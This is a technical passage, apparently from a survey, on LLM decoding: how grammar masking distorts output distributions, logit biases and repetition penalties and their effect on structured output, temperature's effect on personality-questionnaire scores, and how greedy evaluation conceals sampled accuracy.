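The valid mass at each step depends on the tokens chosen before it, so the two distributions are equal only if the product of these masses is the same for every valid text.

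In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an example adapted from Park and colleagues (2024) to show how far apart the two distributions can be. A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The format requires that a string beginning with 0 contain only zeros. Of the 32 possible strings, only 00000 and the sixteen that begin with 1 are valid. All 17 are equally probable under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking allows both digits at the first step, so half of all runs begin with 0. Those runs can then continue only with zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2, and each of the other sixteen strings gets 1/32. The formula gives the same result for 00000, because the valid mass is 1 at the first step and 0.5 at each of the other four, and $\frac{1}{32} / 0.5^4 = \frac{1}{2}$.

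An exact decoder would have to take into account what can follow each token. Let $h(x)$ be the future validity of a beginning $x$, the probability that the unconstrained model would continue it into a valid text. A proof in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) needs only Bayes' rule to show that the correct probability of the next token is

$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x) \times \frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

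In the example, $h$ is 17/32 before the first digit and 1/16 after a 0. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{16} \times \frac{32}{17} = \frac{1}{17}$. Masking in effect replaces every nonzero $h$ with 1.

The same thing happens in AdapTrack's function-name example. A programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library needs the rank of a matrix. The model gives 57.44 percent to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.21 percent to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and very little to the unrelated `matrix_power`. Masking cannot block the token "matrix", because some valid names begin with it. Once the decoder has written "matrix_", masking blocks "rank", which had 99.59 percent of the probability at that point, and most of that probability goes to "power". The model gives the correct function 96 times the probability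 of `matrix_power`, yet masking produces `matrix_power` almost three times as often as the correct function.

### How large the distortion is

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the total effect of masking by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked distribution and the model's own. Since $\ln(q(y)/p(y))$ is the sum of $\ln(1/\alpha_t)$ over the steps, the divergence is the average of that sum over masked texts:

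$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\sum_t \ln \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\right]$$

If the valid mass is 0.5 at each of ten steps, the total is $10 \times 0.693$, or 6.9 nats.

Part of this number comes from the format itself, not from masking. Any decoder that writes only valid texts is at least $\ln(1/Z)$ from the unconstrained model, and the exact restricted distribution is exactly that far away. Suppose every valid text had a valid mass of 0.5 at ten steps and 1 at the rest. One in 1,024 unconstrained texts would then be valid, and masking would reproduce the restricted distribution exactly while being $\ln 1{,}024 \approx 6.9$ nats from the model. In the binary example, masking is 1.39 nats from the model. Of these, 0.63 are unavoidable, and the other 0.75 measure how far masking skews the choice between valid strings (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

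### Formats that leave no room for working

Reddy and colleagues tested six post-trained models on MATH500 to separate the effect of masking from the effect of mentioning the format in the prompt. They also tested their own method, in which a model writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the formatted answer under masking with the draft in its context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

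| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | Format described in the prompt | Format described, with masking | Draft first, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

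Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues attribute the masking loss to the low valid mass of formatting tokens such as the opening brace, which gets little probability from a model that would otherwise begin with "Ok". But if every valid text opens with the same tokens, their valid masses are the same for every text and cancel out, so they cannot favour one answer over another.

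A more likely cause is that the format prevents the model from working the problem out. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the format has a single field for the final answer. The masked model answered 27, which is the intermediate value 2x − 1. With a draft in its context, it correctly answered 14. An exact sampler of valid texts would not have prevented this error, because the model would still have had to answer without any working.

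Drafting also did better than using extra computation on masked answers. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 13 masked answers scored 73 percent on average across the models, while a single draft followed by formatting scored 78 percent. Even with drafting, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed 18 points below its score without masking, which is surprising if the second pass only has to copy a finished answer into a field.

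### Formats that lead into dead ends

When valid answers begin with different tokens, the skew between them can be the main problem. Li and colleagues tested this with 419 TensorFlow functions that need a longer name in version 2 than in version 1. The constraint allowed only names that exist in version 2, but the models tended to begin with the old ones. The table shows how often the base model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B was right with one greedy attempt. Li and colleagues propose a correction, AdapTrack, that can return to an earlier token when a branch turns out badly.

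| Task | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions, test built for this problem | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| The same functions in code from GitHub | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| General programming (HumanEval) | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |

Masking helped in the first two tasks, because a name that does not exist is always wrong, but it missed much of the possible gain. The problem is smaller in ordinary programming. Li and colleagues point out that the slight loss from masking on HumanEval has another cause. A correct checker would accept every program that passes the tests, so masking would not change any passing program that greedy decoding writes. The type checker they used must therefore reject some good programs.

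### Sampling valid texts in the right proportions

Rejection sampling is the simplest exact method. The decoder generates whole texts without any constraint and keeps the first valid one. This takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is about 1.9 for the binary strings but 1,024 if the valid mass is 0.5 at each of ten steps. The sampler in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) saves attempts by avoiding prefixes that have already proved invalid.

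Other methods estimate future validity. Park and colleagues' ASAp algorithm starts by treating every unexplored continuation as valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes how it removes the probability of each invalid beginning it finds, so later samples come closer to the right proportions. It can take thousands of samples to start converging. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares the procedure to sampling without replacement, which works well when a few errors hold most of the invalid probability. If there are many errors, the algorithm has to find each one before it can avoid it.

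AdapTrack keeps similar estimates but also corrects the text it is writing. In the matrix example, the correct probability of "matrix" falls from 60.46 to 0.55 percent once AdapTrack finds that "rank" is forbidden. The decoder therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of $0.55/60.46$, or 0.91 percent, and otherwise goes back and draws a different token. Li and colleagues prove that this gives the right proportions among the texts explored so far. On the TensorFlow tests, AdapTrack ran the network 20 to 60 percent more often than masking. With 2,000 texts per problem, it was 2.1 nats closer to the model's distribution than masking on string-manipulation problems, but only 0.1 closer on logical formulas about binary numbers. ASAp was slightly further away than masking on both.

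Özgü and colleagues estimate future validity before decoding. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unconstrained texts from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, recorded whether each was valid, and trained a small logistic regression to predict validity. The regression uses the candidate token, along with the position in the grammar and the partial word that the masking software already tracks. The decoder multiplies each permitted token's probability by the prediction and rescales. The table shows the divergence they measured between each method and the model's distribution over valid texts, averaged over 14 grammars for binary-number formulas.

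| Method | Divergence (nats) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples per grammar | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| Trained correction | 0.04 | 2.52 |
| Trained correction, candidate token only | 0.13 | 2.45 |

The correction took less time than masking, probably because it avoids dead ends that force long completions. The comparison is harsh on ASAp, since 100 samples are far too few for it to converge. The measure also counts only valid texts that appeared among 1,000 samples from the model, so it misses any probability that masking moves to texts the model would almost never write. Results were mixed on a small test with database queries, and masking was the closest to the model on one of the four queries.

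A decoder that preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid texts can still give poor answers if the model ranks those texts badly. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the model, using reinforcement learning to reward valid outputs that are likely under the original model and from which it can reconstruct the input. Across three tasks, this training raised the scores of Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding under masking. However, the largest model recognised names better without this training when it used beam search (0.857 against 0.787 on a scale from 0 to 1). Any change to the grammar also requires new training.

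### Logit bias

A logit bias is a number $b$ that the decoder adds to one token's logit. Its effect is easiest to express in odds, the token's probability divided by the probability of everything else. If the token's logit is $z$ and the exponentials of all other logits add up to $R$, the odds are $e^z/R$. Adding $b$ turns them into

$$\frac{e^{z+b}}{R} = e^b \times \frac{e^z}{R}$$

Adding a bias of 5 to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by 148. This raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.13 and a probability of 0.01 to 0.60. A bias of −5 divides the odds by 148, which lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.007 but lowers 0.99 only to 0.40. If the decoder applies a temperature of 0.5 after the bias, the bias doubles along with the logits, and the factor becomes about 22,000.

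Biasing one token does not change the ratios between the others, and adding the same bias to several tokens preserves the ratios among them. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "no" has 0.01, a bias of 100 on both gives them two thirds and one third. For one-token answers, a large equal bias on every permitted answer reproduces the model's distribution over those answers exactly. Masking does the same in this case because it is equivalent to a bias of minus infinity on every forbidden token.

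A bias applies to tokens, not words, so a ban on "stand" also removes "understand" if the tokenizer splits that word into "under" and "stand". As with truncation, the probability of the banned token goes to other continuations of "under".

### Presence and frequency penalties

Presence and frequency penalties are negative biases that the decoder sets itself, depending on the text so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for the OpenAI versions:

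$$z'_v = z_v - a\, n_v - d\,[n_v > 0]$$

The decoder subtracts $a n_v$ from the logit of token $v$, where $a$ is the frequency penalty and $n_v$ is the number of times the token has appeared. It also subtracts the presence penalty $d$ once if the token has appeared at all. A presence penalty of 1 divides a used token's odds by 2.7, however often it has occurred. A frequency penalty of 0.5 divides them by 1.6 after one occurrence and by 148 after ten.

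The growing penalty can create a new kind of loop. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), a token may repeat until its penalty is too high, and then the decoder picks another token and repeats that one.

### The multiplicative repetition penalty

The repetition penalty in most open-source software comes from Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*. They wanted the reliability of greedy decoding on factual questions without its tendency to loop. Their rule divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a number $\theta$, and they found that about 1.2 worked well. The rule fails for negative logits, because dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5 and makes the token more probable. Programmers therefore changed it to

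$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v / \theta & \text{if } z_v \ge 0 \\ z_v \times \theta & \text{if } z_v < 0 \end{cases}$$

The penalty's effect depends on whether a logit is positive and how large it is, but the softmax uses only differences between logits, so training leaves their zero point arbitrary. In the table, the logits of two tokens always differ by 1, which gives the first token a probability of 0.73 before any penalty. The table shows that token's probability after each of four penalties is applied to it alone. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) examines the normalised version as a repair. This version multiplies the logarithm of the token's probability by $\theta$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

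| Logits | No penalty | Multiplicative, 1.2 | Presence, 0.5 | Normalised, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 12 and 11 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| −1 and −2 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

With logits of 12 and 11, the multiplicative penalty reduces the first logit from 12 to 10, which reverses the order of the tokens. With logits of 2 and 1, it reduces the first only to 1.67, so the order stays the same.

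Models differ widely in where zero falls among their logits, so the same repetition penalty can be much stronger in one model than in another. Hollows found that 17 percent of the logits of already used tokens were positive in GPT-2, against 95 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At the median value of the highest logit, a penalty of 1.3 divides a used token's odds by about 22 in GPT-2 Large and by about 300 in the Qwen model.

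To isolate the effect, Hollows ran five models twice with greedy decoding, adding 5 to all logits in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. Without a penalty, the two runs produced identical text. With a multiplicative penalty of 1.3, 58 to 96 percent of each model's 40,000 tokens differed between the runs, while a presence penalty and the normalised version of the multiplicative penalty changed none. These percentages overstate how many token choices the shift changed directly, because once two texts differ, almost everything after that point differs too. In most models, though, the first difference typically came within the first ten tokens.

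### Text that has to repeat

A repetition penalty applies to necessary repetitions as well as loops. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) gives the examples of "=", "(" and "[", which programs use constantly, and *LZ Penalty* mentions spaces and full stops in ordinary prose.

Hollows tested repetition penalties by having Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON records for 200 real schemas. Without a penalty, 97 percent of the records were valid. With a multiplicative penalty of 1.1, the default in the program Ollama, 95.5 percent were valid, and with 1.3 only 23 percent were. Most of those valid records came from schemas with no required fields, which need few brackets and quotation marks. The results were similar in two other engines, vLLM (24 percent) and llama.cpp (29 percent). With llama.cpp's default setting, which penalises only the last 64 tokens, the share fell to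 12 percent, because the next token needed in a structured text is often one that was used recently.

The collapse between 1.1 and 1.3 follows from the formula. If the top token has a positive logit $z$ and has already appeared, and the runner-up has not, greedy decoding switches to the runner-up when the gap between their logits is smaller than $z(1 - 1/\theta)$. For a logit of 24.8, the median for the top token in this model, this limit is 2.3 at a penalty of 1.1 and 5.7 at 1.3. At 1.3, greedy decoding therefore passes over a quotation mark with a probability of 0.99 for a runner-up with 0.005, whereas at 1.1 it keeps the quotation mark by a wide margin. In a test on code with another model, StarCoder2-7B, this condition predicted almost every switch correctly.

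With the normalised version, 97 percent of the records were valid at 1.3, mostly because it is much weaker than the ordinary penalty at the same setting. It raises a token's probability to the power $\theta$, which hardly changes a probability close to 1. For a token with a probability of 0.999 to lose to one with 0.0005, $\theta$ would have to be about 7,600. The normalised version therefore has trouble breaking the high-probability loops that penalties are meant to prevent. For six of the seven models Hollows tested, no setting up to 10 reduced repetition as much as the ordinary penalty does at 1.3.

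Hollows considers presence and frequency penalties safe for structured text because they do not depend on the zero point. That is plausible for a small presence penalty, which stays the same however often a token repeats. A frequency penalty grows with each repetition. At 0.5, it takes 15 off the logit of a quotation mark that has appeared thirty times, nearly three times what the multiplicative penalty of 1.3 takes off a logit of 24.8.

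## Does temperature change a model's persona and measured traits?

The same chatbot can seem livelier or less kind at a high temperature than at a low one. Researchers have studied this mostly with personality questionnaires, which Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave to GPT-3 as early as 2022. Later studies that varied the temperature reached different conclusions about whether it matters.

Temperature could have three effects on a model's answers. It could spread out the answers of one persona, so that a kind character sometimes gives a grumpy answer. It could move the average score on a trait, so that the model scores as less agreeable. Or it could bring out a different persona, whose answers differ on all traits. On most questionnaires, a wider spread is enough to move the average without a change of persona.

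### How a wider spread moves the average

A typical item is a statement such as "I like to help people", which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Suppose a model gives ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.70.

| Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Chance of answering 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 5.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4.90 | 0.33 | 92% |
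| 1 | 4.56 | 0.79 | 70% |
| 2 | 3.99 | 1.20 | 47% |
| Very high | 3.00 | 1.41 | 20% |

The model is the same in every row. Its most likely answer is at the end of the scale, so the other answers can only pull the average down. An item with probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 would have a mean of 3 at every temperature. The shift is therefore largest for traits on which a model's answers are extreme. Reversed items, such as "Don't talk a lot" on an extraversion scale, don't change this, because the scorer turns a 5 into a 1 and the average still drifts towards 3.

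If the answer is a single token, these numbers follow entirely from the five probabilities at a temperature of 1.

### What a change of persona would look like

A model's answer can also be a mixture of characters. Suppose a warm character has a weight of 0.8 and a curt one 0.2. The probability of an answer $v$ is then

$$p(v) = 0.8\, p_{\text{warm}}(v) + 0.2\, p_{\text{curt}}(v)$$

The decoder receives only the sum of the two characters' probabilities. If each reply is one token and each question starts a new conversation, temperature reshapes that sum, and the model never settles on either character. In a longer reply, the first word may determine the character, as in the enthusiastic and sceptical forum replies. The warm character then appears in 94 percent of replies at a temperature of 0.5 and in 67 percent at 2.

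To tell the two cases apart, a researcher must have the model answer many items in each of many conversations. Suppose a trait score averages 12 items like the one in the table. If the answers vary independently, the score's standard deviation between conversations is about 0.23 at a temperature of 1. If each conversation instead settles on either a warm character that averages 4.5 or a curt one that averages 2.5, the standard deviation is at least 0.8 however many items are averaged, because the answers in a conversation rise and fall together.

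### Studies with Big Five questionnaires

Most questionnaire studies use the Big Five, a standard model in psychology that describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). The clearest report of a temperature effect is *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* by Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025). They gave the 60 statements of the BFI-2 questionnaire to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 9B, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They prompted each model to respond like a human taking a personality test and to give only a number from 1 to 5.

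As temperature rose, neuroticism fell (correlation −0.59) and extraversion rose (0.50). The correlations for the other three traits were between −0.19 and 0.16, and none was significant. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou point to psychological research that links creativity to high extraversion and low neuroticism, but say they do not treat temperature as a psychological construct.

A simpler explanation is that scores drift towards the middle of the scale as temperature rises. This would produce both results if, at low temperature, the models scored above 3 for neuroticism and below 3 for extraversion. The correlations can't show whether this happened, because they give the direction of a change but not its size or starting point. The analysis also pooled the six models, although they differed significantly on every trait except neuroticism. It probably used 21 averages, one per temperature,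 because the correlation of −0.19 would also have been significant with all 126 combinations of model and temperature. Each model answered each item only once per temperature, which Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou list as a limitation.

*RealBehavior* (2023) reports the opposite result for three older OpenAI models, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. The researchers gave the models two Big Five questionnaires, with 100 and 120 items, at five temperatures from 0 to 1, and judged the influence of temperature minimal. The standard deviation of each trait score across temperatures was only 0.02 to 0.14 on the five-point scale. Scores differed far more between models. On the 120-item questionnaire, conscientiousness was 2.95 for text-davinci-001 and 4.67 for text-davinci-003.

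However, the researchers asked each item four times at every temperature above 0 and kept the most common answer, which hides part of temperature's effect. In the example, a single draw at a temperature of 1 gives a 5 in 70 percent of cases. The most common answer among four draws, with ties broken at random, is a 5 in about 85 percent of cases, the same as for a single draw at a temperature of about 0.65.

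### Words and moral questions

Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BFI*, replaced the questionnaire with word association. Their Core Sentiment Inventory contains 5,000 common nouns and verbs in each of two languages, and the model labels each word "comedy" or "tragedy", whichever it associates more with the word. The model sees 30 words at a time and goes through the list twice in different orders. The optimism score is the share of words it labels "comedy" both times, and the pessimism score is the share it labels "tragedy" both times. The remaining words count as neutral.

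One study varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for three models and reported minimal variation in their scores. Qwen2-72B's scores hardly changed, but those of the other two models did. Llama 3.1 70B's optimism score fell from 0.449 to 0.390, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.479 at temperature 0 to 0.575 at 0.1, then declined to 0.520 at 1.

GPT-4o's jump probably has little to do with temperature. Its result at temperature 0 stands out from the other runs at that temperature, in which it saw 10, 20, 50 or 100 words at a time and scored between 0.505 and 0.554. In the unusual run, it also refused to choose in 4 percent of its answers, compared with less than half a percent in the others.

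The scoring rule would produce this slow decline. If a model labels a word "comedy" with probability 0.8 at a temperature of 1, the probability that it does so twice in a row is 0.64. That rises to 0.89 at a temperature of 0.5, and would be 1 under greedy decoding, apart from the effect of word order. The optimism score therefore falls as answers spread out, even for a word the model still usually labels "comedy". Llama's labels also drifted towards an even split. If each neutral word counts as one "comedy" and one "tragedy", its share of "comedy" labels fell from about 57 to 53 percent.

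Word order had a larger effect than temperature. Llama failed to label 24.5 percent of the words the same way in both passes at a temperature of 0, and 27.3 percent at a temperature of 1.

Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) found something similar for moral judgements in *SaGE*. They identified the moral rule that each of a model's answers seemed to follow, and measured consistency by how similar these rules were. They asked the model each of 500 moral questions five times in the same words, and also asked five paraphrases of each. As the temperature rose, consistency fell for the identical questions but hardly changed for the paraphrases.

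Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model and does not depend on temperature, but the result for identical questions contradicts the claim about temperature. A better reading is that paraphrasing already varies the answers so much that random sampling adds little. The variances of independent sources add, so if paraphrasing alone gives a standard deviation of 1 and sampling alone gives 0.3, together they give 1.04. The score also measures only whether answers agree with one another, so a model whose moral views changed with temperature could keep the same score.

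### Personas that a prompt assigns

The studies so far did not assign the model a persona, though developers often do so in the prompt. Williams and colleagues tested how temperature affects such personas by comparing phi-3's answers with the World Values Survey. They prompted the model to answer as, for example, a person born and raised in Germany or a person with conservative views. Its answers varied less than those of real members of these groups.

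Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 made the answers only slightly more varied. Williams and colleagues measured variety by the variance of the answers, which would be 0.25 if they were split evenly between the two ends of the answer range. Under persona prompts, the variance rose from 0.068 to 0.078 and remained below the human level. Replacing the prompts with versions of the model fine-tuned on each group's writing had more than three times that effect, raising the variance from 0.075 to 0.109 at a temperature of 0.9, often above the human level.

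Temperature has little effect on a model's answer when the model is nearly certain of it. At a temperature of 0.9, between 6 and 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the persona, received the same answer in all 500 samples. An alternative answer that never appears in 500 samples most likely has a probability below 0.6 percent. Even doubling the temperature would raise a single alternative from 0.6 percent to only about 7 percent.

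Invalid answers became much more common as the temperature rose, especially from the fine-tuned versions. Between 5 and 6 percent of the persona-prompted answers were invalid at a temperature of 0.9, as were 5.5 to 14 percent of those from the fine-tuned versions, compared with less than 3 percent in the human survey.

Discarding invalid answers can change a score. With one-token answers, it doesn't distort the results within an item, because temperature changes the ratios between valid answers in the same way whether or not other tokens are present. But the survey prompt required a copy of the full option, such as "4: Agree strongly", and longer options have more tokens where an error can occur. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a two-token option and a six-token one, and each token has a 10 percent chance of making the answer invalid. After the researcher discards the invalid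 answers, the short option makes up about 60 percent of those left.

A prompt can also change behaviour far more than temperature does. In *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, Newsham and Prince (2025) study agents that imitate office workers to mislead hackers. They gave GPT-4o 500 schedules and had it repeatedly choose which task to do next. One measure, scaled from 0 to 1, was the longest stretch of the original schedule that the agent kept intact. Without a persona, it fell from 0.64 at a temperature of 0 to 0.46 at 1.6. At a temperature of 1, it was 0.56 without a persona and 0.10 when the prompt described someone low in conscientiousness, who put reading and social media before work. They tested the personas only at a temperature of 1, so their results do not show whether a higher temperature would weaken them.

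In principle, temperature should change a model's persona and measured traits. Suppose an assertive persona sticks to its opinion with probability 0.9 and an accommodating one with probability 0.5. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 0.75 and 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.25. More generally, temperature divides the difference between two personas' log-odds by $T$.

*Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this. Two agents independently labelled passages from online mathematics tutoring and discussed any disagreement, and a third, neutral agent decided if they could not agree. Across six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and more than 77,000 decisions, temperature affected whether and when the agents agreed. Agents with different personas took longer to agree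 than agents with the same persona in four of the six models, and a higher temperature reduced the difference in three of those four. The higher temperature may have made the personas more alike, but it could also have narrowed the gap by causing random disagreements between agents with the same persona. Neither temperature nor persona reliably made the labels more accurate.

### How long a persona lasts

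Small differences at each turn can add up over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot playing a pirate has a 0.02 probability of dropping the accent at the start of each reply, and that once it does, the text so far keeps the accent from returning.

| Temperature | Chance of dropping the role, per reply | Still in character after 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 98% |
| 1 | 2% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 3% |

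The model's preferences are identical in the three rows, but a user would say the character is stable at 0.5 and unstable at 1.5. The calculation covers only roles that end through an unlucky draw. A long conversation can also change the probabilities, for example if the instruction to play a pirate loses influence as the text grows. Once dropping the accent becomes the more probable choice, a low temperature makes the model more likely to lose the role.

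### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of temperatures. *RealBehavior* and Ma and colleagues stopped at 1, whereas Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou went up to 2. Post-training tends to concentrate a model's answers, and most of the shift in a concentrated distribution happens above 1. For example, if answers scored 1 to 5 had probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.009, 0.04 and 0.95, the mean would be 5.00 under greedy decoding, 4.94 at a temperature of 1 and 4.60 at 2. A study of this model that stopped at 1 would therefore miss the clear effect found by one that went up to 2.

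For the same reason, we can infer little about base models from these findings. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou chose models tuned for conversation, and OpenAI had trained the three text-davinci models to follow instructions. A base model usually has a wider distribution, so its average should change more with temperature.

Another part of the disagreement comes from unreliable measurements. *RealBehavior* also tested the reliability of its questionnaires and found it lowest for extraversion, one of the two traits that changed in the BFI-2 study. On the 120-item questionnaire, repeated tests of the same model correlated at only 0.29 for extraversion, against 0.84 or more for the other traits. On both questionnaires, a standard index of how well a scale's items agree with one another was negative for extraversion, compared with about 0.9 for people. With answers this inconsistent, a trend in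 a single run over 21 temperatures is weak evidence, even if it is statistically significant.

A model's questionnaire scores can also differ from the personality its free text suggests. *RealBehavior* had the same models describe how they would behave in everyday situations, such as at a party or on a date, and trained classifiers to label the personality implied by each description. Across models and temperatures, these labels agreed well with the questionnaire scores for emotional stability (correlations of 0.94 and 0.88) but poorly for extraversion (0.30 and 0.08). A change in temperature could therefore raise a model's extraversion score without making its ordinary writing more outgoing, or make the writing more outgoing without changing the score.

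None of the questionnaire studies could have detected a change of persona. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou gave the model each item in a separate prompt, as did *RealBehavior*, and Williams and colleagues drew the answers to each question independently. Williams and colleagues mention an alternative in which each answer depends on the earlier ones, so that the model completes the whole survey as a single respondent.

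### What a trait score describes

A trait score depends on the model, the temperature and, often most of all, how the researcher asks. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's scores on Ma and colleagues' word-association test. The first row uses the standard setting, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Setting | Optimism | Pessimism | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Comedy" or "tragedy", 30 words at a time, temperature 0 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
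| Temperature 1 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 10 words at a time | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 100 words at a time | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| "Enjoyable" or "unpleasant" | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| "Good" or "bad" | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Replacing "comedy" and "tragedy" with "good" and "bad" moved the optimism score almost five times as far as raising the temperature from 0 to 1. In the values survey, Williams and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in half of the samples. This changed the average answer by about a fifth of the scale's length, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

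Comparing mean scores between models can also make a difference in certainty look like a difference in helpfulness. At a temperature of 1, the concentrated distribution above gives a mean of 4.94 and the one in the first example gives 4.56, so the model with the concentrated distribution seems more helpful by 0.38 points. But both models rank the five answers in the same order, and at a temperature of 0.5 the model from the first example would score 4.90.

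Temperature never changes the ranking of one-token answers, so a model's most likely answer is the same at every temperature, at least for one exact wording. An average score is a weaker basis for claims about a model, because a mean of 3 can come from a model that always answers 3 or from one that answers 1 and 5 equally often. Researchers who can read the probabilities avoid this ambiguity by publishing the probability of each answer. If the provider withholds them, researchers can report how often each answer occurred, along with the temperature and the share of invalid answers.

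## What greedy and fixed-setting evaluations conceal

Many researchers test a language model by decoding greedily, once per prompt. The score then describes answers built from the model's most likely token at each step, but most users receive sampled answers, which can differ a great deal from the greedy ones.

### How a greedy test rounds probabilities

Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts with one token, and only two answers are possible, one good and one bad. If the bad answer has a probability of 0.4 on every prompt, greedy decoding always picks the good answer, and the measured failure rate is 0 percent. If the probability is 0.6, the measured failure rate is 100 percent. Unmodified sampling would produce about 40 bad answers in the first case and about 60 in the second.

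The greedy test rounds every probability to 0 or 1. A model that gives the bad answer with probability 0.45 looks as safe as one that gives it with probability 0.001, and an update that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 seems to take the model from never giving the bad answer to always giving it. Rounding errors can also cancel out across prompts. If the probability is 0.4 on half of the prompts and 0.6 on the other half, greedy decoding and sampling both give an average of 50 percent, although the greedy result is off by 0.4 on every prompt.

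With more than two possible answers, greedy decoding can choose a bad answer whose probability is below one half. If a bad answer has a probability of 0.4 and two good ones have 0.3 each, the greedy test shows a 100 percent failure rate, even though sampling from these probabilities would give a good answer 60 percent of the time.

### Accuracy under greedy decoding and sampling

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with unmodified sampling on seven benchmarks in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, drawing 16 to 128 answers per question. For some of the models they tested, the table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on the programming test HumanEval. The sampled scores are averages over 128 runs.

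| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 | 81.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 25.9 |

Greedy decoding scored higher in every row, as one would expect if the right answer is usually the most likely one. The gap is widest in programming, where one wrong token can break a program. A developer who relied on Llama-3-8B's greedy score of 58.5 percent but sampled at a temperature of 1 would see about half that rate. On a corrected version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, the two methods never differed by more than 3 points. Sampling did slightly better for most models on AlpacaEval, where another model judges replies to mostly simple, open-ended requests.

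Greedy decoding can also change which of two models scores higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, Qwen2-7B scored 23.7 under greedy decoding and Llama-3-8B scored 23.5. Under sampling, Qwen2-7B scored 16.1 and Llama-3-8B scored 18.4.

On GSM8K, greedy decoding added 17 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, 27 for the 1.5-billion version and 12 for the 7-billion version, so the effect did not shrink steadily with model size. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In La Rosa's newer comparison, greedy decoding helped some models and slightly hurt others.

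One GSM8K question illustrates this rounding. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if he attends so few that each one costs more than $10. He has to attend six, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B answered 4 under greedy decoding, so a greedy test would count the question as solved, but 89 percent of the model's 128 sampled answers were wrong. Even the greedy answer was correct by luck, because the model got it by subtracting the $6 price of a class from 10.

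A model can be capable of more than its greedy score shows. Song and colleagues cite a study in which at least one of 256 sampled answers from Llama-2-7B was correct for 97.7 percent of GSM8K questions. Using that ability, however, requires a way to identify the correct answer among the 256.

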